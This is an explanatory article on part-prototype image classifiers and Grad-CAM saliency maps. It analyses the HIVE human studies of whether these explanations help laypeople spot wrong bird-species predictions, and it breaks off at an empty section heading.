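# Part-prototype networks and saliency maps in human tests of debugging

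## What are part-prototype networks and saliency maps, and how can they help find errors?

Part-prototype networks and saliency maps are two ways to show people why an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes, gave a particular answer. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which turn an image into a class using millions of learned numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why the network gave an answer. A part-prototype network has a more restricted design. It scores each class by comparing regions of the new image with patches from training images, and it can display the pairs it compared. A saliency method works on an ordinary network without changing it and produces a heatmap of the image regions that mattered for the answer. Researchers have promoted both as tools for catching a classifier's mistakes.

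Much of the work uses CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each marked with body parts and a bounding box. Related species may differ only in a wing bar or the color of the throat, so identifying them depends largely on small parts. Few laypeople can name the species, so participants in an experiment have to rely on the explanation. According to the dataset's page at Caltech, some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large general dataset on which most of the networks discussed here were first trained. Accuracy figures on CUB may therefore be somewhat inflated, though the overlap affects a part-prototype network and its ordinary counterpart alike.

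### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the original part-prototype network. Its first stage, the backbone, consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network plus two small extra layers. The backbone converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, that encodes one region of the photograph. The rest of the network uses only these 49 vectors.

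The second stage compares them with the prototypes. A prototype is a vector of the same length, learned during training, and it belongs to one class; the CUB version has ten for each species, 2,000 in all. For every pairing of a prototype with a region, the network computes the distance d between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match (d² = 0) scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.40, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. The score drops steeply and then flattens, so nearly all of its range covers very close matches. It also has no unit, so a newcomer can't tell from the number alone whether a match is strong. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker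 matches a head prototype at 6.499 and its wing matches a wing prototype at 4.392. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) say that, in practice, scores of 4 or more are very high in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, a critique of how well such scores match human judgment.

Next, the network takes the highest of each prototype's 49 scores as a measure of how strongly the part is present anywhere in the photograph. The full grid of scores, enlarged to the size of the photograph, gives a heatmap of where the match occurred. Finally, the network computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 maxima for each class, and a standard function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

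Suppose a toy network has two classes, crow and gull, with two prototypes each. Each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, and the second gull prototype comes from a patch of sea. The network receives two photographs of the same crow, one taken over land and one over water.

| Prototype | Over land: d² | Score | Over water: d² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow, head | 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
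| Crow, wing | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Gull, head | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Gull, patch of sea | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| **Total for crow** | | **3.09** | | **3.09** |
| **Total for gull** | | **0.79** | | **5.30** |

The model classifies the bird as a crow over land, with a probability of about 91 percent, but classifies the same bird as a gull over water. The sea contributes 4.61 of the gull's 5.30 points. The table is a small version of the explanation ProtoPNet gives its user, which is a list of scores with a picture beside each one.

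### How training ties prototypes to photographs

Training runs in three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes learn together. The weights of the final sum stay fixed meanwhile, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. Training minimizes

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the true class a low probability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms. The clustering loss, Clst, takes each training image, finds the smallest d² between any of its regions and any prototype of its own class, and averages these values over all images. Pushing the average down means that every image comes to contain at least one region close to one of its class's prototypes. The separation loss, Sep, does the same with the prototypes of all the other classes and puts a minus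 sign in front, so that lowering it drives those prototypes away. A head prototype for the clay-colored sparrow incurs a penalty if it matches Brewer's sparrows as well.

After the first stage, a prototype is a point in an abstract space with no corresponding picture. The second stage, projection, moves each prototype onto the nearest region vector from the training images of its own class. The prototype is now the encoding of a real image patch, which the network can show. Chen and colleagues display the patch by drawing the smallest rectangle around the pixels whose match with the prototype is in the top 5 percent for that image. Moving the prototypes could change how the network classifies images, but they proved that if the moves are small relative to the distances between prototypes and image regions, every image that the network classified correctly by a sufficient margin keeps its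 class.

The third stage of training adjusts only the weights of the final layer. It penalizes weights that link a prototype to a class other than its own, which brings them close to zero, so the network scores each class almost entirely by adding up positive evidence. On cropped CUB photographs, the networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbones without prototypes, and with the two VGG backbones they were slightly more accurate.

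Neither loss requires a prototype to show part of the bird. If gulls in the training set usually appear over water and crows do not, a prototype of sea lowers both losses, because it is close to some patch in most gull photographs and far from every patch in the crow photographs. The sea is then a confound, a feature that goes with a class in the training data without defining it, and the prototype that responds to it is a confounded prototype. Chen and colleagues found that a prototype whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes usually shows background, and that the network can discard it automatically. That rule works for sky that appears behind every species, but it would miss the sea in the toy example, because nearly all the nearest patches would be labeled "gull".

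Several later designs replace distance with the angle between the two vectors. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, reports that this change makes the original ProtoPNet far less sensitive to its training settings. ProtoTree, introduced by Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, places one prototype at each fork of a binary decision tree and sends the image one way if the part is present and the other way if it is absent. After pruning, a tree for CUB has roughly 200 prototypes and uses about eight of them per photograph.

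### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Saliency methods do not change the network's design. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer, the deepest layer that still preserves information about position. That layer outputs feature maps, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each is a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells in the VGG network) whose values are high where some learned pattern occurs.

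The user picks a class, and y is the network's score for it before softmax. For each cell of each map, backpropagation gives the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), the rate at which y would rise if the activation in that cell increased. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the Z cells of a map to get a single importance weight for the map, and then adds the maps together in proportion to their weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

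heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence in favor of the class. If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their activations are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and shows up on the heatmap. A cell where they are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which ReLU sets to zero. The heatmap is then enlarged and laid over the photograph, where it looks like a soft blob of color. The method works on almost any convolutional network without retraining. But it is an approximation, because it uses one average weight per map in place of the later layers' computation. The network also never uses the heatmap to reach its answer.

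The best-known objection to such maps comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of ProtoPNet. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a saliency map shows where the network is looking but not what it does with that part of the image. Its example is a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. It is less clear how far this objection applies to Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues designed to separate classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's two maps pick out the two animals, whereas some older methods give nearly identical maps for both. A harder case is a photograph of one bird with a heatmap for each of four similar species. If Rudin is right, those heatmaps should be of little use for identifying the correct species.

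Heatmaps and prototypes can each be either built into a model or added afterwards. BagNet, introduced by Brendel and Bethge (2019) in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, has built-in heatmaps. It computes the evidence for each class separately in every small patch of the image, at most 33 pixels across, and averages it to get the class score, so the heatmap shows the values used in the calculation. Prototypes can also be added afterwards. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes a newer part-prototype network, reviews methods that extract them from a trained classifier without altering its predictions. A comparison of only ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM therefore changes both the form of the explanation and whether it is part of the model's computation.

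### Two jobs that both get called debugging

One job is to spot that a single prediction is wrong. A person sees one photograph, the model's answer and its explanation, and must decide whether to accept the answer. The measure of success is how often the person accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. Nauta and colleagues describe something similar when they point out that a user can trace a ProtoTree's misclassification back through the forks to the one responsible. But their user already knows that the answer is wrong, which a person doing this job has to work out.

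The other job is to find a confound that the model relies on and get rid of it. This involves studying the model, usually over many images, and it succeeds if the repaired model does better where the confound is missing or misleading. In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and its accuracy on a separate test set was only 82 percent. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, which suggested a gender bias. A count of the training images confirmed this, as 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class constant, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90 percent.

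People can correct a part-prototype network by identifying prototypes it should not use. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird classifier whose training photographs of one species, the crested auklet, all contain a small blue square. The network learns a prototype that represents the square. Once a person points it out, the paper's method, ProtoPDebug, retrains the network to avoid it.

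Someone who is good at checking individual predictions may not be good at finding confounds, and vice versa. In the toy example, the network classifies a photograph of a real gull over water correctly, largely because of the sea. Someone checking individual predictions should accept this one, but someone looking for confounds should be alarmed by the same scoring sheet. If a network confuses two sparrows only because they look alike, the prediction is wrong but there is no confound to remove.

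### The claim under test

Advocates of part-prototype networks hold that an explanation built into the computation should serve both jobs better than a heatmap added afterwards. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot always be faithful, meaning that it cannot always agree with what the model computes, because otherwise it could replace the model. The explanation will therefore sometimes mislead, and a person looking for a fault has to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation. This objection doesn't apply to ProtoPNet's scoring sheet, because the model computes its answer from the scores on it. Bontempelli and colleagues apply this to repair, arguing that a confound can influence the output only through some prototype, so inspecting the prototypes should expose it. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*,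 go further and say that users can easily identify flaws in these models, and that the difficulty is the slow retraining needed to fix them.

ProtoPNet is transparent only from the similarity scores onward, and everything before them is an ordinary deep network. A score of 4.61 means that two vectors lie close together. *This looks like what?*, a survey of the field by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), notes that such a score doesn't show whether color, shape or texture brought them together. The developers of MERL's *PixPNet*, a later variant, also contend that the regions ProtoPNet highlights do not truly correspond to parts of the object. The explanations are also long, since the case for a single species on CUB includes ten prototypes, each with its source photograph, heatmap, score and weight. Even a faithful explanation may therefore not help a person catch errors, and only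 experiments with people can show whether it does.

Such experiments are scarce compared with new designs. Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025, of which 45 present methods and three are analyses. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) was the first to test ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet with human participants, and it included Grad-CAM for comparison.

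## Can people tell from an explanation whether a prediction is correct?

Kim and colleagues at Princeton University released an early version of HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) in December 2021 and published the full study at a computer vision conference in 2022. Earlier researchers had often just asked people which of two explanations seemed more reasonable, or which of two models they would trust more. Kim and colleagues considered such opinions a weak guide to usefulness, so they gave people tasks with right and wrong answers.

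### How the group set up the studies

The group ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all. Eleven studies used CUB and eight used ImageNet. Each paired one kind of explanation with one task, and a few repeated a heatmap study with class names or example photographs added. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. According to *Supplementary material for “HIVE”*, they had to live in the United States, have completed more than 1,000 jobs and have an approval rate of at least 98 percent. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Every study used ten different sets of photographs and gave each set to five people, so that a few unusual photographs could not determine the result.

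The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not use prior knowledge. Even for the unfamiliar birds of CUB, participants saw "Species 2" instead of the name of the bird the model predicted. Hiding names mattered even more on ImageNet because its classes include everyday objects, and anyone can match the word "tripod" to a picture of one.

Before starting, participants read a description of the method in everyday language, with "previously-seen photos" in place of "training set". They also saw the explanations for one correct and one incorrect prediction. Each method used a different model, and accuracy on CUB was 81.0 percent for the ordinary network used with Grad-CAM heatmaps, 74.2 percent for BagNet, 79.9 percent for ProtoPNet and 81.7 percent for ProtoTree. After pilot studies, the group settled on a simplified ProtoPNet explanation that showed each prototype beside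 the matching region of the new photograph but left out the similarity scores and weights.

### Judging one prediction at a time

In the agreement task, a participant sees one prediction with its explanation and says whether the prediction is correct. Each person judged ten photographs in random order, of which the model had classified five correctly and five incorrectly. They answered on a scale from 1 (confident that the prediction is incorrect) to 4 (confident that it is correct), so a 3 or a 4 means that the person accepted the prediction. The results for CUB were:

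| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Average accuracy | Mean rating, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% | 2.9 / 2.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 3.0 / 2.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 59.8% | 3.0 / 2.4 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51.6% | 2.8 / 2.7 |

The average accuracy gives equal weight to accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. With Grad-CAM, participants accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and rejected 32.8 percent (100 − 67.2) of the wrong ones, for an average of 52.6 percent. With ProtoPNet, participants accepted 73.2 percent of the correct predictions and rejected 46.4 percent of the wrong ones, for an average of 59.8 percent.

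People recognized correct predictions about equally well with Grad-CAM and with ProtoPNet. Nearly all of ProtoPNet's advantage comes from wrong predictions, which its users accepted less often than Grad-CAM users did, by 13.6 percentage points. Based on the averages and standard deviations that Kim and colleagues report, this gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. ProtoPNet was also the only method whose wrong predictions received an average rating below 2.5, the middle of the scale.

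Participants who saw ProtoTree's explanations did about as well as chance. Kim and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 53.6 percent in their text, slightly above the 51.6 percent average of the two halves, but even the higher figure is not significantly different from 50 percent. They considered whether the tree structure had confused people. In another version of the study, participants marked the first step of the tree that they disagreed with, and accuracy was again close to chance, at 52.8 percent. However, participants answered 86.5 percent of the questions correctly on a practice tree that sorted fruit by color, count and shape, so they could evidently follow a decision tree. They more likely had trouble judging whether a small patch of one bird was present on another.

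The ranking of the two heatmap methods reversed on ImageNet, where Grad-CAM's users averaged 57.8 percent and BagNet's 50.8 percent. On CUB, BagNet had led by 6.4 points. A lead of this size can therefore depend on the photographs or on the particular model behind the explanations. ProtoPNet's lead over Grad-CAM on CUB is only slightly larger, at 7.2 points, and it can't be checked on a second dataset because Kim and colleagues did not run the prototype networks on ImageNet.

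The heatmaps for wrong predictions may have been so convincing partly because they usually highlight the bird. On the CUB test photographs, the group found that the hottest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the bird's outline for 92 percent of correct predictions and 83 percent of wrong ones. A network that mistakes one sparrow for another still bases its answer mostly on the sparrow, so a heatmap centered on the bird is weak evidence that the predicted species is right. Rudin makes a similar objection to saliency maps. But participants don't seem to have relied on the heatmap's position in any simple way, since their confidence had almost no correlation with this measure or with two others of how well the heatmap covered the bird.

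### How much of the problem is bias?

Kim and colleagues interpret the agreement results as confirmation bias, meaning that people who receive an explanation tend to believe the prediction even if it is wrong. Averaged over the methods, participants found about 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The cause is less clear, because all 19 studies showed explanations. No group saw predictions alone, and such a group might have trusted them just as much. Participants could also have accepted most predictions without confirmation bias if they expected the models to be as accurate as they usually are, which is roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of ordinary CUB test photographs. That expectation would have been wrong here only because the researchers had arranged for half of the predictions to be wrong.

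Being too lenient is also different from being unable to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how psychologists separate the two. Applied to this task, the theory assumes that each prediction leaves a person more or less convinced, and that the person accepts it if the conviction passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the person accept more correct predictions and more wrong ones. The only way to accept more of the correct ones while also accepting fewer of the wrong ones is for the two kinds to feel more different. The measure of that difference is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which is the distance between the average conviction for correct predictions and for wrong ones, in standard deviations. It can be estimated from the two acceptance rates:

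d′ = z(share of correct predictions accepted) − z(share of wrong predictions accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that a person can't tell the two kinds apart at all. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, someone with a d′ of 2 says yes to 93 percent of the cases where yes is right and to 31 percent of those where it is wrong. For HIVE's agreement task on CUB, the formula gives:

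Grad-CAM: d′ = z(0.724) − z(0.672) = 0.595 − 0.445 = 0.15

ProtoPNet: d′ = z(0.732) − z(0.536) = 0.619 − 0.090 = 0.53

The value is 0.50 for BagNet and 0.09 for ProtoTree. By this measure, ProtoPNet's users were more than three times as sensitive as Grad-CAM's, but sensitivity was low in both groups.

The same model can estimate how much the leniency reduced accuracy. If participants had set their thresholds exactly halfway between the two averages, favoring neither answer, the expected accuracy would be 53.0 percent with Grad-CAM and 60.4 percent with ProtoPNet. The actual figures were 52.6 and 59.8 percent, so bias accounts for less than one percentage point of the shortfall, and almost all of the rest comes from low sensitivity. Warning people not to trust explanations too readily would make them reject more wrong predictions but also more correct ones, and the total number of errors would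 hardly change. Such a warning could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one, as it may in medicine.

These values of d′ are only a guide, because they come from acceptance rates pooled over all 50 participants in a study. Ideally, one calculates d′ for each person and then averages. But HIVE's participants judged only five correct and five wrong predictions each, and z is infinite for anyone who accepted all five of either kind. *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, a psychology paper with a similar difficulty, describes pooling as a legitimate alternative when there are many people but few trials for each. However, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, an analysis of reasoning experiments, points out that pooling distorts the result if people differ in ability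 or leniency. Suppose one person accepts 93 percent of correct predictions and 69 percent of wrong ones, while a stricter person accepts 31 percent and 7 percent. Each has a d′ of 1, but their averaged rates of 62 and 38 percent give a d′ of only 0.62.

Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations differed a great deal in the share of wrong predictions they rejected. With only five photographs per person, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual figure was 35.9 points for ProtoPNet and 24.3 for Grad-CAM. Some people apparently caught most of ProtoPNet's errors and others caught hardly any, although some sets of photographs may have been easier. There is little sign that anyone was consistently good at the task with Grad-CAM.

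### Choosing among four explanations

In the distinction task, a participant sees one photograph with explanations for four candidate classes and picks the correct class, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. Kim and colleagues treat this as their main test because a person comparing four explanations can't approve them all. The candidates are the model's four highest-scoring classes if it classified the photograph correctly, and otherwise its three highest-scoring classes and the true one.

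The group had to adapt the task for the prototype networks. Four full ProtoPNet explanations can contain 40 prototypes, so ProtoPNet participants saw only four photographs each. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and needs up to ten decisions for a photograph, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. ProtoTree participants therefore saw the model's path down to the last two nodes and decided for themselves whether the prototype at each node was present in the photograph, which led them to one of four classes. For both networks, participants saw only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

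For Grad-CAM and BagNet there was an additional question, in which participants picked the class that they thought the model had chosen. The results on CUB were:

| Explanation | Found the correct class, model right | Found the correct class, model wrong | Found the model's choice, model right | Found the model's choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
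| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not asked | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not asked | not tested |

Grad-CAM did better here than Rudin's objection would suggest. On correctly classified photographs, its users did almost three times as well as guessing, so its heatmaps for different species must differ in some way that laypeople can see. On wrongly classified photographs, however, users found the correct species only 26.4 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

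Answers to the additional question help explain the drop. On the wrongly classified photographs, 53.6 percent of answers identified the class the model had chosen, so people could often tell its choice from the heatmaps. When the model is right, a person who can identify its choice will answer both questions correctly. The success rates on the two questions were nearly identical for those photographs, at 71.2 and 69.2 percent. People may have used the strength of the color as a cue. The researchers put each group of four heatmaps on a common scale, so a class with weaker evidence would have had a paler heatmap.

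Someone checking a classifier's answer already knows which class it chose. A person who ignored the explanations and always agreed with the model would find the correct class for every photograph it classified correctly and for none of the others. High scores on correctly classified photographs are therefore weak evidence of whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes. Scores on wrongly classified photographs are more relevant, but they exist only for the two heatmap methods.

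BagNet's results fit poorly with the view that people benefit when an explanation is part of the computation. BagNet's class scores come directly from its heatmaps, so people only need to pick the strongest of the four to find its choice. They did so for half of the photographs that BagNet had classified correctly and for 30.0 percent of the others. People identified a network's choice far more often from Grad-CAM heatmaps, which play no part in the network's decision. Kim and colleagues infer that the heatmaps for BagNet's leading classes look alike to people. The differences that determine BagNet's choice may be too small for a person to see.

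On ImageNet, accuracy on correctly classified images was lower, at 51.2 percent for Grad-CAM and 38.4 percent for BagNet. Accuracy on misclassified images was close to chance. Kim and colleagues repeated both studies with the class names visible, thinking the names might help when an image contained several objects. Accuracy on correctly classified images fell slightly, to 49.2 percent for Grad-CAM and 34.8 percent for BagNet. They suggest that the names may have drawn people toward whichever heatmap best covered the named object.

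### Why the two tasks favor different methods

ProtoPNet scores 7.2 points higher than Grad-CAM on the agreement task but 16.7 points lower on the distinction task. BagNet also beats Grad-CAM on agreement and loses to it on distinction, while ProtoTree comes last on both. The 16.7-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The reversal may occur because the two tasks require different comparisons. To judge a single prediction, a person needs some idea of how good the evidence should be. A Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't provide this, since a soft blob over a bird looks much the same whether the predicted species is right or wrong. ProtoPNet gives the person something to compare. If it matches a red patch on this bird's head to a brown one on a bird of the predicted species, the person can see that the match is bad. In the distinction task,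 people can compare the candidates with each other and only need to notice that one explanation is stronger than the other three, which is easier with four heatmaps side by side than with four long lists of bird parts.

The agreement task is much closer to the job of checking individual predictions. The group's early version did not use it for heatmaps, reasoning that a heatmap is supposed to show faithfully what the model did, whether or not that matches human intuition, so it would be unfair to ask people if they agreed with it. That is a good reason not to score a heatmap by how sensible it looks, but the final version asked about the prediction, which is either correct or incorrect. Kim and colleagues still describe the task mainly as a gauge of confirmation bias, though the difference between the two acceptance rates also measures whether an explanation helped people spot errors.

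### Time, confidence and the price of an explanation

ProtoPNet had an advantage on single predictions, but its studies also took the longest, averaging 13.6 minutes compared with 6.9 for Grad-CAM, 6.6 for BagNet and 10.4 for ProtoTree. Participants spent some of the extra time rating how alike each prototype and its matching region looked, a task the heatmap groups did not have.

Participants rated their understanding of the method three times on a five-point scale, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after they read the description, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after they saw their score. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and none wrote that they had expected to do worse. The ratings were also a poor guide to which explanations worked. In the distinction studies on CUB, ProtoPNet's users rated their understanding at 4.1 on average before the task and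 Grad-CAM's users at 3.4, but Grad-CAM's users found the correct class more often.

At the end, participants imagined a second model that gave no explanations and entered the lowest accuracy at which they would switch to it. For low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for a class, they wanted it to be on average 6.2 percentage points more accurate than the model they had just used. The average rose to 8.2 points for medium-risk uses, such as monitoring wildlife, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as identifying a sick bird so that it could get the right treatment. Opinions varied widely: one person would have switched for a gain of 1 percent, while another wanted a large gain because a model without explanations could not be questioned when it was wrong. Even the lowest average is larger than ProtoPNet's loss of accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests, which was at most 3.5 points.

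The agreement results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy people would gain by using the explanations to decide which predictions to accept. Suppose that ProtoPNet classifies 1,000 typical CUB photographs, 799 of them correctly, and that people accept correct and wrong predictions at the same rates as in HIVE. They would accept 585 correct predictions and 108 wrong ones, so 84.4 percent of the accepted predictions would be correct, 4.5 points more than the model's own 79.9 percent. With Grad-CAM, accuracy would rise 1.1 points, from 81.0 to 82.1 percent. In both cases people would also reject about three in ten predictions, most of them correct. These gains are approximate, since the acceptance rates might well change if people knew that most predictions were right, but both are smaller than the 6.2 points that participants asked for when the least was at stake.

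## Was the comparison between prototypes and Grad-CAM fair?

ProtoPNet led Grad-CAM on HIVE's agreement task, but Grad-CAM led on the distinction task. Besides different explanations, the groups saw the output of different models and different amounts of information about the predicted species. Kim and colleagues designed a separate interface for each method and tried to present each as favorably as possible. Even so, some of the remaining differences could explain ProtoPNet's lead, and others could explain Grad-CAM's.

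### Photographs of the predicted species

ProtoPNet's explanations contain patches of training photographs, so its users could compare the bird with others of the predicted species. Grad-CAM's users saw only the bird and its heatmap. According to *Supplementary material for “HIVE”*, the group therefore ran the agreement task again for both heatmap methods, this time with three example photographs of the predicted class. These are the results on CUB, with ProtoPNet's for comparison and d′ calculated as before:

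| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Average accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 32.8% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM with photographs | 83.2% | 36.8% | 60.0% | 0.62 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 42.4% | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| BagNet with photographs | 83.6% | 44.4% | 64.0% | 0.84 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 46.4% | 59.8% | 0.53 |

The photographs raised Grad-CAM's average by 7.4 points, which put it level with ProtoPNet's, and BagNet's average rose above both. On ImageNet, the average rose from 57.8 to 61.0 percent for Grad-CAM and from 50.8 to 60.0 percent for BagNet.

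This suggests that much of ProtoPNet's lead came from showing people what the predicted species looks like. Someone who sees a yellow throat on the bird and white throats on the three examples can reject the prediction without knowing how the network works. If so, developers could get much of the benefit by showing a few training photographs next to any ordinary classifier's output.

The two groups still made different mistakes. With the photographs, Grad-CAM's users accepted correct predictions 10.8 percentage points more often than without them, but rejected wrong ones only 4.0 points more often, a gain smaller than its standard error. ProtoPNet's users rejected wrong predictions 9.6 points more often than Grad-CAM's users did with photographs, though this gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. In practice, this may make little difference to how often an accepted prediction is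 correct. If people checked 1,000 typical CUB predictions at these rates, those with Grad-CAM and photographs would accept 794, with 84.9 percent of them correct, and those with ProtoPNet would accept 693, with 84.4 percent correct.

In ProtoTree, a prototype at a fork of the tree helps to sort many species, so its photograph need not show the predicted species. ProtoTree is therefore not a clear counterexample, even though its explanations also contain training photographs and its users did about as well as chance.

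Kim and colleagues compared their results with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanation, reasoning that a prediction with its class name hidden contains no relevant information. That is true of a bare label such as "Species 2", but three photographs beside the label do provide relevant information. Another group that judged predictions from the photographs alone would have helped to settle whether the comparison was fair, by showing whether the heatmap added anything and whether ProtoPNet's matched parts did.

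### The numbers that ProtoPNet's users did not see

Kim and colleagues removed the similarity scores, the weights, the heatmaps and the total for each class. They also shuffled the prototypes, which ProtoPNet normally lists from highest to lowest score. They wanted to know which pairs people consider similar, and a visible score or a ranked list could have swayed the ratings. They also wanted to leave out most of the technical detail for participants who knew little about machine learning. For similar reasons, they showed the evidence for one species or four instead of all 200.

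These choices are sensible for a study of what people consider similar, but they weaken the test of ProtoPNet as a transparent model. In the toy example of the crow over water, HIVE's explanation would show a well-matched pair of sea patches and a poorly matched pair of heads, but not that the answer depends almost entirely on the sea. Advocates of part-prototype networks value the scoring sheet that reveals this, and HIVE's participants never saw it.

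In the distinction task, Grad-CAM's users could see how strong the evidence was because the four heatmaps shared a color scale, while ProtoPNet's users had to weigh four sets of patches without any numbers. This may explain part of Grad-CAM's 16.7-point lead. In the agreement task, however, the researchers scaled each Grad-CAM heatmap separately, so its hottest point always had the maximum color. A weakly supported prediction then looked as hot as a strongly supported one, and Grad-CAM lost its lead.

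ProtoPNet may also have had an advantage because its users had to rate the similarity of every pair before they answered, while Grad-CAM's users could glance at a heatmap and move on. Kim and colleagues had pruned the network from 2,000 prototypes to 1,669, or about eight per species, so each person in the agreement task rated roughly 80 pairs. Some of ProtoPNet's success with wrong predictions may therefore come from the closer look that the ratings required. In the distinction task, people had to make around 130 ratings for only four photographs, which could just as easily have tired them out.

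### Different photographs and different models

Grad-CAM's users saw ten photographs in the distinction task instead of four, but this matters little because the published comparison uses only the five that their model had classified correctly. It is a more serious problem that ProtoPNet's users saw no misclassified photographs, so Grad-CAM's lead in this task comes entirely from photographs on which the model had made no error.

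A pilot study in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) partly fills this gap. It followed HIVE's approach with 33 participants and included misclassified photographs for every method. Participants picked the true species among four candidates 40.4 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 39.4 percent with ProtoViT, a newer part-prototype network. When the model was right, they succeeded 49.0 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 54.0 percent with ProtoViT. These percentages are consistent with each person seeing three photographs per method, about half of them misclassified. Success on the misclassified photographs would then be roughly 32 percent for Grad-CAM and 24 percent for ProtoViT, both close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The sample is too small to rank the two methods, but it provides no evidence that prototypes would have helped people where heatmaps failed.

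HIVE also used different models for the two methods. Grad-CAM explained a 50-layer network, while ProtoPNet used a 34-layer backbone. The 1.1-point gap in their accuracy is unlikely to matter in the agreement task, where the researchers fixed the share of wrong predictions. But different networks misclassify different photographs, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. Whatever the explanation, a gull labelled as a crow would probably be easier to notice than one sparrow species labelled as another.

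Each study used only ten sets of photographs, with five people per set. If some sets were harder than others, people who saw the same set would tend to get similar scores, and 50 participants would provide less information than 50 independent ones. The true standard error is larger than the simple one by a factor of

√(1 + 4ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of two people with the same set, and 4 is the number of other people who shared it. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the factor is 1.34. ProtoPNet's 13.6-point lead on wrong predictions would then shrink from 2.2 standard errors to 1.7, which is no longer significant by the usual standard. Kim and colleagues themselves list the small samples as a limitation, along with the distance between their tasks and real uses, such as a bird expert choosing a tool.

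Other researchers have nevertheless adopted these figures as a benchmark. *EPIC* (2025), which proposes a way to explain ordinary trained networks through prototypes, lists ProtoPNet's score for correct predictions as 0.732 ± 0.249, the same as HIVE's result. Comparing a new method with that number also means comparing results from different participants and photographs.

### A test with the scores left in

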